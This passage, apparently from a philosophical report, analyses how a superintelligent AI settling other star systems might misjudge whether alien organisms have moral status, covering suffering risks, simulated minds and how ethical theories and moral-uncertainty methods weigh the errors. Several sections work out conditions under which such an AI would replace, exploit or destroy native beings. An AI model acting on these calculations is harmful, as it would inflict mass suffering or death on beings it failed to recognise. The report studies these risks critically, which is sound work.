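The AI could have several uses for copies of alien minds and organisms. A mind that evolved to manage something complicated might make a good worker, and copying it might be easier than designing a new one. Part of that mind, such as whatever steers the creature away from damage, might make a good component. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, suggests that people might also populate virtual worlds, for entertainment or biology, with alien-like creatures whose digital brains are as sophisticated as those of real animals. He also discusses seeding barren planets with life. If the AI mistakes a living mat of cells for mere chemistry and finds it useful for changing an atmosphere, it could spread the mat to every suitable planet within reach.

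Mistakes are harder to catch when digital minds run fast, because more harm can accumulate before anyone checks. Carlsmith describes a *Black Mirror* episode in which police officers leave a criminal's digital copy running at a thousand years per minute and go home for Christmas. In one day, the copy lives through more than a million years. Running minds faster doesn't, however, raise the total suffering that a given amount of computing can produce, because the same hardware could run more minds slowly.

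### Suffering risks

Researchers call the possibility of harm on this scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", with significance measured against the future suffering that we should expect and can influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead defines them as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

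The yardsticks can give different results for a single star. If the AI mistreats a millionth of the minds that one star can support, it mistreats 10¹⁹ of them at a time, roughly a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Their suffering would probably meet Sotala and Gloor's standard, which compares it with all past suffering on Earth, including that of animals. It might still be negligible compared with the suffering expected across 10²² settled stars.

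Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, enough of the population suffers terribly that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

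A well-meaning AI that misjudges an alien mind is most likely to cause astronomical suffering without an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article gives the example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This is the same ratio as one star full of misery to ten billion flourishing ones. The article counts this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, and the civilisation as a whole would look like a success.

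### Which routes depend on misattribution

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into incidental (a side effect of pursuing some large goal), agential (somebody intends the harm) and natural (nobody's action causes it). Harm from misattribution is incidental. Better attribution would prevent only some incidental suffering, because an AI can also cause it while knowing that its victims have minds.

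Sotala and Gloor describe two places where the suffering might occur. The first is in "suffering subroutines", parts of an AI's own machinery that feel pain. Pain is widespread in animals because it guides behaviour, so an AI might give its worker robots something like it if that were the most efficient way to control them. The second is in simulations of sentient beings that the AI runs to learn something and then deletes; Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

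Sotala and Gloor list anthropocentrism as a cause of both. If its makers gave the AI concern only for humans, or for minds that resemble human ones by some criterion, it could be indifferent to all other minds, with under-attribution built in from the start. An AI with broader concern could make the same mistake case by case, by underestimating the probability that something has a mind.

The other causes of these harms don't require any mistake about minds. An indifferent AI may know that its workers suffer and give that no weight. A classical utilitarian AI, which counts suffering and happiness equally, may decide that a humane design would take too long to develop. If leaving a star idle for a year forgoes 10²⁵ years of good life, this AI should, by its own reasoning, accept nearly 10²⁵ years of life among its workers that is as bad as the forgone life is good, in order to save a year.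 Extortion even requires the target to believe that the threatened beings are minds, because otherwise the threat to torture them wouldn't work.

Carlsmith warns against treating moral status as the central issue in every historical wrong. Slaveholders knew that slaves were conscious, and most people accept that pigs on factory farms feel pain. Likewise, an accurate estimate of p is useless if the AI then ignores H. The numbers of slaves and farmed animals followed from what technology made profitable. Sotala and Gloor point out that advances in seafaring enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which shipped close to 12 million Africans, and they cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012.

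Misattributing moral status is a particular danger in simulations, because the AI may run them to find out whether the natives are sentient. Tomasik expects that a superintelligence curious about extraterrestrials might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets. The AI in the star-system case has reason to simulate the moon in detail, so that it can watch how the thing there evolved and test how it reacts to damage. If the thing can suffer, the AI will have made copies of it suffer to find that out. Observing the moon from orbit avoids this problem, though it may take much longer.

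The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article gives a reason to expect more suffering than value from indifferent processes, though it concedes that unrecognised minds could just as well be happy and that exploiting them might then even do good. What people value is complex and easily spoiled, so fewer arrangements of matter contain it than contain something bad. Sotala and Gloor add a more specific reason, based on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses while positive ones build up an individual's general resources. An AI that supplies its workers with everything they need has a use for the specific responses but little use for workers who build up their own resources.

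### Torres and Ćirković

The philosopher Phil Torres argued in 2018 that space settlement would probably lead to enormous suffering. Settlers would split into many posthuman species with different minds and traditions, and because no common authority could keep the peace, they would live in permanent fear of war. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that s-risks belong in any plan for the future but finds Torres's scenario unpersuasive.

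Most of his reply is about war. He attributes aggression and attachment to territory to natural selection, and argues that posthuman minds would leave these traits behind. Attackers would also have to send forces across interstellar distances against defenders with an overwhelming advantage, and they would have no reason to plunder while billions of undefended stars are available. He calculates that the weapon Torres mentioned, which could tear the galaxy apart, would need the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. He also objects that if diversity causes war, it would do so on Earth too, so Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity everywhere.

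None of this protects beings that the AI fails to recognise. The AI doesn't need to be aggressive to use a moon it believes is empty, and whatever lives under the moon's ice can't defend itself. Ćirković himself makes an exception to the defenders' advantage when one side has vastly better technology, which he considers possible when posthumans meet aliens.

In the short part of the dispute that bears on misattribution, Torres imagines planets converted into computers on which billions of simulated beings suffer. He thinks the future would hold so many people that someone would run such simulations. Ćirković answers that this leaves out the upside of simulations, which he says would counterbalance the suffering "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That claim is too strong, because some such theories hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. His answer also assumes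 that happy and unhappy simulations must come together. An AI that knew which of its programs were minds could keep only the happy ones, but it couldn't make that choice if it misattributed moral status.

### A mindless substitute

An AI may not need to use other minds to get work done. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy": they farm animals in cruel conditions because that is the cheapest way to get meat, and they would stop if growing it from cells became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. An AI could choose the substitute even when it uses slightly more resources.

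As an illustration, suppose that 100 copies of an alien mind do work that supports 100 good lives. A mindless program running on the same resources is 10% less efficient and supports 90. By using the alien copies, the AI gains only the difference, so R is 10 good lives. If the copies are moral patients and suffer, H is 100 bad lives. When one bad life is as bad as one good life is good, the threshold is

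R/H = 10/100 = 10%.

When a bad life is ten times as bad, H is equivalent to 1,000 good lives and the threshold is 1%. The threshold is the same for 100 copies as for 10²⁵, because R and H grow in proportion.

The numbers of workers and beneficiaries do matter. Let l be the efficiency loss, w the number of workers behind each good life, and b the badness of a worker's life relative to the goodness of a beneficiary's. The AI should use the substitute when

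p > l / (w × b).

If each good life needs ten workers, the 10% threshold falls to 1%. If one worker supports ten good lives, the threshold rises to 100%, and the AI would use the alien copies at any probability below that.

The substitute might also be a moral patient. If both would suffer equally, the AI should compare the threshold with the difference between the two probabilities. For example, if an alien copy has a 12% chance of being a moral patient and its substitute has a 4% chance, the difference is 8 percentage points, which is not enough to justify a 10% loss.

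The threshold depends on how good the substitute is. If the substitute lost 90% of the output, the threshold would be 90% for equally weighted lives and 9% if suffering counted ten times as much. Sotala and Gloor suggest that because pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to do its job. Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The AI could instead change the workers. Pearce thinks that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", responding to greater and lesser pleasure without pain. That might remove the suffering from H, though altering a mind without its consent may itself be wrong.

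Searching for a substitute is usually worth the time, because even a thousand years of delay would be a far smaller loss than the 10% in the example. An AI that sets p at zero would never search, and would use the alien copies for even the slightest gain in efficiency. If it was wrong about them, it would have made a whole workforce suffer for that gain.

### How long people have failed to recognise pain

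Doctors commonly operated on newborns without adequate pain relief into the 1980s. *The fetal pain paradox* recounts that early neurological studies had concluded that newborns lacked the brain structures and connections needed to feel pain. Clinicians therefore discounted the signs of pain they saw during bedside procedures. During surgery they often paralysed the baby, which made signs of pain even harder to see.

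*Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces the denial of infant pain back to 1890 and finds it in the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics. Practice did not change for most of a century after that.

Concern about drug risks, as well as disbelief, contributed to the practice. Chambers (2018), in *Introduction to special issue on innovations in pediatric pain research and care*, recalls two common beliefs of the 1970s and 1980s, that babies couldn't feel pain and that anaesthetics were too risky for them. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, says that clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that newborns were insensitive to pain. Under the rule, some doctors may have set p too low and others R too high.

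A 1987 paper by the anaesthetists Kanwaljeet Anand and Paul Hickey undermined both reasons. It helped establish that newborns have large physiological stress responses to painful procedures, and that adequate anaesthesia, supposedly a risk to them, was associated with fewer complications and deaths. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* quotes the paper's conclusion that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to older patients.

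Evidence may not have been enough without publicity. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits personal stories as much as evidence. One was that of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and died five months later. Carlsmith reports that the doctor had told Jeffrey's mother, Jill, that nobody had ever shown that babies feel pain. She campaigned until others paid attention. Even then, practice lagged behind belief. A later trial protocol, *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, reports that infants in intensive care undergo about ten painful procedures a day and receive specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time.

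These babies had several advantages over anything the AI is likely to meet, since they belonged to the same species as their doctors, they cried, and they had parents who could speak for them. Some patients can eventually speak for themselves. Kate Bainbridge's doctors assumed that she was unconscious after an inflammation of her brain, but she recovered and described how frightening and painful their procedures had been. An alien mind might have no one to speak for it and show no behaviour that the AI would recognise as distress.

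A single case can't show how long these errors typically last, and errors that nobody has corrected can't be counted at all. An AI might also investigate much better than twentieth-century medicine did. But if it used one ten-billionth of a star's computing power to run copies of alien minds and took a century to notice its mistake, it would put 10¹⁵ century-long lives through whatever it was doing to them.

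An AI that destroys moral patients may never discover its mistake. The former diplomat Michael Michaud, writing about interstellar probes, worries that a probe's instruments will reflect its designers' assumptions about life. The probe could miss unfamiliar life, and its report that a planet is lifeless could lead to colonisation. If the AI then dismantled the planet, it would destroy the evidence that might have corrected the report. Exploited minds keep running, so the AI can examine them again.

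### A cosmic host

So far H has included only harm to the natives. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that a new superintelligence may also be accountable to others. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. It might care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, and it might support norms for how civilisations should behave.

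The host could influence the AI in two ways. If they met one day, the host could use the AI's treatment of weaker beings as some evidence of what to expect from it. The host could also act from a distance, by predicting how the AI behaves and letting that prediction affect how the host treats things the AI cares about in places the host controls. If the AI took this into account, it would have a prudential reason to treat the natives well even if it cared nothing for them.

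That cost might not fit inside H. Bostrom notes that others may scrutinise the method behind a choice as well as the choice itself. An AI that takes a moon with a 5% chance of holding moral patients has acted recklessly even if the moon turns out to be empty. If K is the cost of being an AI that does such things, it applies with or without natives:

EV(use) = R − pH − K.

The threshold is then (R − K)/H. With R = 1 and H = 1,000, a K of 0.5 would halve the threshold from 0.1% to 0.05%. If K were greater than R, the AI should leave alone any site a host would consider doubtful.

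All of this depends on several speculative premises. The host has to exist, and Bostrom's main reasons for thinking it does are the simulation argument and the possibility of an infinite universe or a multiverse. In an infinite universe or a multiverse, most of the host's members would be forever out of the AI's reach, so they could influence it only through predictions. They would have to predict the AI well, and the AI would have to care about something they control. They would also have to agree on norms, though Bostrom allows that they might be uncoordinated or in conflict.

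Finally, the norms would have to protect beings like those on the moon. Bostrom lists several ways a cosmic order might weigh interests, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, more votes for the powerful and one vote per joule of free energy. If votes were allocated by energy, the thing under the ice would have almost none. A host with such norms might penalise the AI for leaving the star unused, and K would then count against protection.

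## How ethical views weigh the two errors

So far this report has counted every life equally, whether it belonged to a native or to a digital mind that the AI had yet to create. Many people would reject that, and their reasons affect both R and H. But the claim that under-attribution is the worse error is supposed to hold whichever ethical view is correct.

### Is under-attribution worse in general?

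Three ethical traditions seem to support the claim that wrongly denying moral status is worse than wrongly granting it. Longtermists, who give special weight to the far future, expect that digital minds could one day exist in astronomical numbers, so failing to recognise them could cause astronomical suffering. Utilitarians add up welfare, and they count an unrecognised mind's suffering as much as anyone else's. Deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights, hold that we wrong a person by using them as a tool, but that nobody is wronged if we mistake a tool for a person and treat it accordingly. If all three agree, even a small chance of overlooking sentience looks unacceptable.

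Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, calls the consequences of the two errors "profoundly asymmetric". He expects a false positive to misallocate resources, complicate regulation and perhaps harm the economy. A false negative could cause suffering and violate rights, and he adds that highly autonomous systems without adequate governance might turn against humans. He grants that legal personhood would be hard to revoke, because contracts and property claims would come with it. But he asserts this ranking of the errors without a calculation to support it. His proposal doesn't depend on one, since limited legal personhood for AI systems, exercised through companies under human control, would require giving up far less than a star.

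Critics of "erring on the side of expansion" argue that we should instead calibrate the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests we take into account. They warn that expansion could give power to mindless machines, and they point out that the balance of errors depends on how far the circle already extends. While society excludes many obvious moral patients, expansion mostly brings in real ones, but as the circle widens, more of the additions will lack moral status. The R/H rule already allows for this, because the probability p falls as the candidates become more doubtful.

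*Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (Danaher, 2023) sets out the asymmetry argument for sparing a being when we don't know whether it has moral status. If it does, using it is clearly wrong and sparing it is fine. If it doesn't, both are acceptable, and using it brings little benefit. We ought to minimise expected moral costs, so we should spare it. The argument fails in the star-system case because it assumes that using the being brings little benefit. That may be true for a diner who could just as easily order something other than lobster, but not for an AI that could support 10²⁵ minds.

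Danaher thinks ranking the errors requires evidence, and he finds some that points the other way. Joshua Rottman and colleagues asked about 1,000 US residents to place family, strangers, animals and parts of nature within circles of moral concern. People assigned the same total amount of concern whichever groups they favoured, and a third ranked animals and nature above marginalised humans. Danaher cautiously infers that concern for machines could come at the expense of people, but he warns against reading too much into one unrepresentative sample. Even if an AI's concern is not limited in this way, it would still have to divide a limited amount of starlight among those it cares about.

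Danaher adds that we can avoid false negatives about artificial beings by not creating any whose status is doubtful, and he concludes that for them the asymmetry may favour under-inclusion. An AI could apply this advice to its own machines, but not to the natives of another planet, who exist whatever it decides. Danaher also dismisses the resources we keep by wrongly denying moral status as a self-interested gain. Whether that is fair depends on who gets the resources. If they support new people with good lives, that is a large moral gain on some ethical views and no gain on others, so we can't rank the errors without choosing between those views.

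*Dangers on both sides* offers another reason to lean towards protection. People have a poor record with sentient beings that don't look like them and that they profit from ignoring, and they will find it convenient to see AI systems as mere tools. This reason concerns how likely people are to wrongly deny moral status, so it would hold even if the two errors were equally bad. An AI that wants a star has a similar motive to underestimate p. The right remedy is to correct p, because inflating H as well would count the same worry twice.

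### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, and new lives count as much as existing ones. The table again uses the planet of 10¹⁰ natives, but also counts their descendants. Since both populations would last equally long, R/H is the number of minds the AI could support divided by the number of natives.

| What the AI would create | What protection costs | Minds forgone | R/H |
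|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | The whole star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Digital minds | The planet's light only | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁵ |
| Biological people | The whole star | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Biological people | The planet's share only | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the first two rows, the threshold is above 1, so the AI should replace the natives even if it knows that they are moral patients.

In the third row, an AI that is certain the natives have moral status should be indifferent, and one with any doubt should use the star. Uncertainty about status matters in the way the asymmetry argument assumes only in the fourth row, where a chance of about one in two billion that the natives have status is enough to justify protecting them.

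The bottom two rows use Bostrom's very conservative estimate of 10¹⁰ people per star, which implies that the light falling on an Earth-like planet could support only four or five people. With Newberry's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹, the third row becomes 2 × 10⁹ and the fourth about 1, as expected for two similar populations living on the same sunlight. On the total view, then, the natives are safe only if the AI's settlers would need much more energy per life than the natives do.

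So under-attribution is not always the worse error, even for a utilitarian. The argument for a general asymmetry is based on an astronomical number of possible victims and omits the possible beneficiaries, whose number is also astronomical. The argument is stronger for exploitation, where the number of victims grows with the resources the AI uses and a mindless substitute may require few extra resources.

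The objection that this makes the natives replaceable gets stronger if the new lives are poor. Even if each digital life were worth only a hundred-trillionth of a native one, R for the whole star would be ten times H. This is a version of the repugnant conclusion, which holds that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better.

Gottlieb (2023) replies in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that our intuitions about such cases may not be trustworthy. He also points to impossibility theorems showing that every theory of this kind violates some compelling intuition. This is a fair defence of the total view against its rivals, but it doesn't show that the AI is permitted to kill anyone. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* that the total view only ranks outcomes. Someone can accept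 the ranking and still deny that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome.

Switching from the total view to the average view wouldn't help the natives much. The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Natives and their descendants would make up one in 10¹⁵ of the lives around the star, so the AI would care almost entirely about whether its digital minds lived better than the average so far.

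### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by how it affects those who exist or will exist anyway. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument for part of this idea, that if someone had never lived, this could not have been worse for her, because she would not have existed. On this view, the 10²⁵ possible digital minds lose nothing if the AI moves on, so nearly all of R disappears.

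Most of H disappears too, because the natives' descendants don't exist yet and the AI's decision determines whether they ever will. Greaves and Ord describe two versions of the view, both of which would exclude these descendants. Presentists count only past and present people, and necessitarians count only those who will exist in every available alternative. If the natives alive now have 50 years left on average, destroying them loses the equivalent of 5 × 10⁹ century-long lives, a hundred-millionth of the figure that includes their descendants. But with R at zero the threshold is also zero, so any chance that the natives are moral patients justifies protecting them.

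R isn't zero if existing people would gain. Suppose the AI's home civilisation has 10¹² people who could use the star to stay alive for its remaining five billion years. They would gain 5 × 10¹⁹ century-long lives, ten billion times what the natives would lose. If the AI could offer the natives equally long lives, H would be 5 × 10¹⁷ and R/H would be 100, which is just the ratio of the two populations. In both cases the natives lose. However, 10¹² people need only one ten-trillionth of a star's power, so a civilisation that already has a star can keep all of them alive without taking another. (It might still want more if its members wished to become much larger minds.)

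The strict version of this view handles exploitation badly. If the AI makes 10¹⁵ copies of a native and they suffer, their suffering doesn't count, because they wouldn't otherwise exist. Most people drawn to the view therefore add an asymmetry: misery is a reason against creating a life, but happiness is no reason for creating one. Teruji Thomas explains why this asymmetry is hard to reconcile with expected value. If the two are simply combined, a new life with a one-in-a-million chance of misery has negative expected value, because its probable happiness counts for nothing. The AI should then create no lives in any star system, even an empty one. Thomas looks for principles of choice under uncertainty that fit the asymmetry, and arrives at four possible theories that resolve the trade-offs differently.

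Another problem for a strict person-affecting view is that it counts only the effects on those alive now, and the AI might end the natives' civilisation without killing anybody. It could stop them from having children and wait a century for the last of them to die, losing almost nothing by the delay. A defender of the view can answer that the effects on the living would be terrible, because people who know they are the last generation lose much of what they care about. That answer wouldn't apply if the natives had no concept of the future.

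Gottlieb finds the strict view implausible and prefers a moderate one, on which a new happy life counts for something, though less than a benefit to someone who already exists. The moderate view doesn't help this planet. If new lives count a thousandth as much as existing ones, R/H for the whole star is still about 10¹⁵, because the AI has to discount the natives' descendants too. R/H falls below 1 only if a new life counts for less than about 10⁻²³ of an existing one.

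### Rights-based views

If the natives have a right not to be killed, the AI may not kill them for their star, however many minds the star could support. Those possible minds have no competing right, because nobody wrongs a person by failing to create them. So the size of R does not matter when the AI knows that the natives are persons.

The rule "Killing persons for resources is forbidden" doesn't settle what an AI should do when it is uncertain and faces a 1% risk of killing persons. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero gives the cautious answer in the title of his essay "Don't Know, Don't Kill", which *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* cites in a survey of work on the subject. As an absolute rule, this would stop the AI from doing almost anything. Danaher discusses the worry that even rocks have some minute chance of being conscious, and an AI that refused to take any such risk could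 never mine an asteroid.

A fixed cut-off would avoid this but would be hard to justify. If it were 1%, someone would have to explain why the AI may use a site at 0.9% but not at 1.1%, and why the figure stays the same when there is an empty star next door. A more promising answer adapts a principle about suffering from Jonathan Birch. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* quotes him as saying that we should at minimum avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and that suffering isn't gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate attempts to prevent it. For killing, the test would be whether the AI has a good reason to use this particular site and has taken proportionate care to find out who might live there.

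Drivers put pedestrians at risk, but pedestrians also benefit from buses, ambulances and deliveries. The natives would bear all of the risk from the AI's expansion and get nothing in return, so a risk that is acceptable on a road may not be acceptable here. The AI is more like a demolition crew that has to make sure a building is empty. The crew should decide how long to search based on how likely it is that somebody is inside, and should give little weight to the value of the flats that will replace the building.

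Many deontologists think that a sufficiently great catastrophe can override a right, so that one may kill an innocent person to save a city. If losing 10²⁵ possible lives is such a catastrophe, the exception applies at practically every inhabited star, and the right protects almost nobody. A defender of rights could avoid this by holding that only the claims of existing people can override a right. The AI might then be allowed to kill a few natives to save 10¹⁰ existing people, but not to make room for new minds. However, the defender would then have to accept the central idea of the person-affecting view, along with some of its problems.

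It is also unclear which beings have the right. Danaher notes that moral status probably comes in degrees and that a mouse may have some without having as much as an adult human. A creature with a simple mind living under a moon's ice might have a claim against cruelty but no claim to the moon. But a being that feels nothing might have the full right if autonomy alone can give moral status, a possibility that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses in an interview by Qureshi and Wiblin.

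### Suffering-focused views

People who hold suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In the strictest version, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. This makes exploitation very easy to condemn. On this view, the AI should replace an alien worker with a mindless program that can do the same job if there is any chance the worker would suffer and the only loss is some happiness elsewhere.

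If the AI can destroy the planet instantly, nobody there suffers from the destruction, and a negative utilitarian has to count the suffering it prevents. Suppose the natives and their descendants would spend 1% of their time in severe suffering. Over five billion years, that adds up to 5 × 10¹⁵ century-long lives of nothing but suffering, so H is negative. R is negative too, because there would be so many digital minds that even if they suffered for only a millionth of their time, their suffering would add up to 5 × 10²⁶ such lives. On this view, the AI should destroy the natives and leave the star unused, which is neither of the choices it started with.

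In the same interview, Mogensen names negative utilitarianism as one of the two main sources of arguments that human extinction could be desirable. He still thinks extinction would be very bad.

A milder view, on which happiness counts but suffering counts more, can give an even stronger reason to replace the natives than the total view does. Suppose a native has 10 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and a digital mind has 1,000. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the native's life is bad overall and the digital mind's life is good. Replacing the native with the digital mind then both removes a bad life and adds a good one. The same is true for any weight between 10 and 1,000.

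Defenders can respond that killing frustrates the natives' desire to go on living, or they can add a right not to be killed. Either would protect the natives, but the protection would come from the addition rather than from the concern about suffering.

### Life-centred views

A life-centred view protects any site where something lives, even if everyone agrees that the site has no minds. Gottlieb objects that nothing can be better or worse for a being without consciousness. If microbes aren't conscious, he thinks, the reasons to spare them must rest on something other than their own good, such as their scientific value, and other considerations can outweigh those reasons.

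Owe (2022) disagrees in *Greening the Universe*. She holds that organisms, species and ecosystems all have a drive to flourish, interests and wellbeing, though wellbeing means different things for different beings. She also expects moral concern to keep widening, perhaps to plants within a century or two.

Owe finds the highest value in Earth's whole ecosphere and its continuing history, and she wants to spread it into space. That could mean making some planets habitable while leaving billions of others as they are, or building new habitats from scratch. When terrestrial and extraterrestrial nature conflict, she puts terrestrial nature first. She adds in a note that special considerations apply to extraterrestrial life, but doesn't say what they are. An AI that followed her view could make a barren moon habitable, but it would still have to decide how to treat a moon with life under its ice.

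The replacement problem also arises here. If the amount of life is what matters, losing one alien biosphere is a small loss by comparison with what could be gained, since a Sun-like star gives out enough light for about two billion Earth-like biospheres. Someone who values life for its diversity can reject this trade. An independent origin of life adds something that the two-billionth biosphere seeded from Earth does not, so R would grow slowly with each new Earth-like biosphere while H stayed high. This view fits Owe's emphasis on diversity better than her preference for terrestrial nature does.

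### When the AI is unsure which view is right

An AI might be 40% confident in the total view, 35% in a rights-based view and 25% in a person-affecting view. If it acts on the view it finds most likely, it destroys the natives, although it is 60% confident in views that condemn this. Greaves and Ord add that the result depends on how one counts theories. If the AI splits the total view into two variants at 20% each, the rights-based view becomes the most likely.

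The leading alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each option, the AI multiplies the value that each theory assigns by its confidence in that theory, then adds the results. This requires a unit of value that the theories share. The total view and the person-affecting view have a natural one, because they agree about the value of a benefit to someone who already exists.

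Suppose the AI knows that the natives are moral patients. If it uses the whole star, it gains 5 × 10³² lives on the total view and loses 5 × 10⁹ on the person-affecting view, so it should go ahead if its confidence in the total view is more than about 10⁻²³. Sparing the planet and using everything else would give up only 2 × 10²³ lives on the total view, but a confidence of one in 40 trillion in that view is enough to justify taking the planet too.

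Greaves and Ord get the same kind of result from much smaller numbers. They imagine settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life on each planet. Doing so would lower the quality of life of everyone on Earth by 10% for a century. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a confidence of one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favor settlement. They say they have some sympathy with readers who would take this as a reason to reject the method.

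Views other than the total view can also dominate. Strictly, the total view dominates as part of a mixture with related "critical-level" views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If the welfare of the AI's digital minds would fall below the mixture's combined critical level, their enormous number becomes a reason to leave the star alone. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that the stakes under views that give extra weight to suffering also grow without limit as the population does. Together, these views would determine whether the AI fills the star, and the natives would barely affect the sum. A rights-based view that treats killing as infinitely bad would dominate all of them, however little confidence the AI had in it.

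Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines it mathematically and proposes two rules that avoid it. One uses the median and the other a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. With 40% confidence in the total view and 60% in views that condemn taking the planet, the median verdict is against taking it, and the 5 × 10³² lives make no difference. A trimmed mean gives the same answer only if it trims enough. If it leaves out the top and bottom 10%, three quarters of the total view's weight remains and still outweighs everything else.

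unless the AI trims at least 40% from each end.

A different remedy is to put the theories on the same scale before averaging, for example by giving each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a related method, variance voting, which equalises the variance of each theory's scores instead of the range. The table uses the simpler method to score three options on two of the views. The 0.995 reflects the half a percent of starlight that the AI might lose by keeping the planet lit. The 0.9 is an assumption, in case the natives also have some claim to their star.

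| Option | Total view | Rights-based view |
|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 1 | 0 |
| Use the star but spare the planet | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| Leave the whole system alone | 0 | 1 |

With 40% confidence in the total view and 60% in the rights-based view, using everything scores 0.4, leaving the system alone scores 0.6, and sparing the planet scores about 0.94. Sparing the planet scores highest for any confidence in the total view between about 9% and 99.4%. The natives survive because the planet they need is worth very little on the total view.

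The result depends on which options set the scale. Suppose the AI scales each theory by the range of value it assigns across everything the AI might ever do. On the total view, one star out of 10²² is then almost nothing, while on the person-affecting view, 10¹⁰ deaths might be 1% of the worst that could happen to existing people. The person-affecting view would then determine the choice unless the AI was almost certain that view was false. So normalising can also let one theory overpower another. Greaves and Ord say that it makes this harder but does not rule it out.

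*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the choice as a negotiation between moral theories. If there is no deal, each theory gets a fallback, such as its worst available result. For each option, the method raises every theory's gain over its fallback to the power of the AI's confidence in that theory, then multiplies the results. It picks the option with the highest product. An option that gives any theory no gain has a product of zero, so the method favours compromises. On the scores above, it picks sparing the planet for any confidence in the total view between 10% and 99.5%.

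In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each theory's representative starts with resources in proportion to the AI's confidence in that theory. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar proposal, under which a donor would give 60% of her earnings to global health charities. If the star's light were divided this way, the total view's representative would get 40% and the other representative 60%. The latter needs only half a percent to keep the natives safe, and could trade the rest for a promise that nobody touches the planet.

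If the only options are to use everything or to leave the system alone, bargaining from the worst-case fallback produces a lottery. An AI with 40% confidence in the total view would have a 40% chance of destroying the natives. This is an odd compromise to offer someone who thinks killing them is forbidden. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a similar doubt about charity. A donor who wants to split her money between two causes would usually prefer that to tossing a coin to decide which one gets it all. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness with normalised theories.

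They also find that bargaining can give different answers depending on how the AI groups its decisions. Suppose it is 60% confident in the total view and decides about the star first and the planet afterwards. The second decision has only two options, so each theory treats one as the best possible outcome and the other as the worst, even though the planet's light is a tiny fraction of the star's. Bargaining then gives the natives a 60% chance of destruction. Normalised averaging does worse if the AI rescales the theories for each decision, because it always follows the view in which the AI has more than 50% confidence, so the planet is certain to be lost. If the AI decides about the star and the planet together, both methods spare the natives at exactly the same level of confidence.

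## What changes when one policy governs many star systems

An AI that spread through a galaxy would apply the same policy on moral status billions of times, so even a small error rate would produce an enormous number of mistakes. A flaw in the policy itself could affect every star system the AI reached.

### A billion false alarms

Suppose the AI reaches 10¹¹ star systems, roughly the number in the Milky Way, and one in a million holds moral patients. That makes 100,000 inhabited systems. The AI has a good test, which detects 99% of inhabited systems and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

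The test finds 99,000 inhabited systems and misses 1,000, but it also flags about a billion empty ones. Only about one in 10,000 flagged systems is inhabited, so an AI that protects them all gives up 1% of the galaxy, and almost all of that area has no one in it to benefit.

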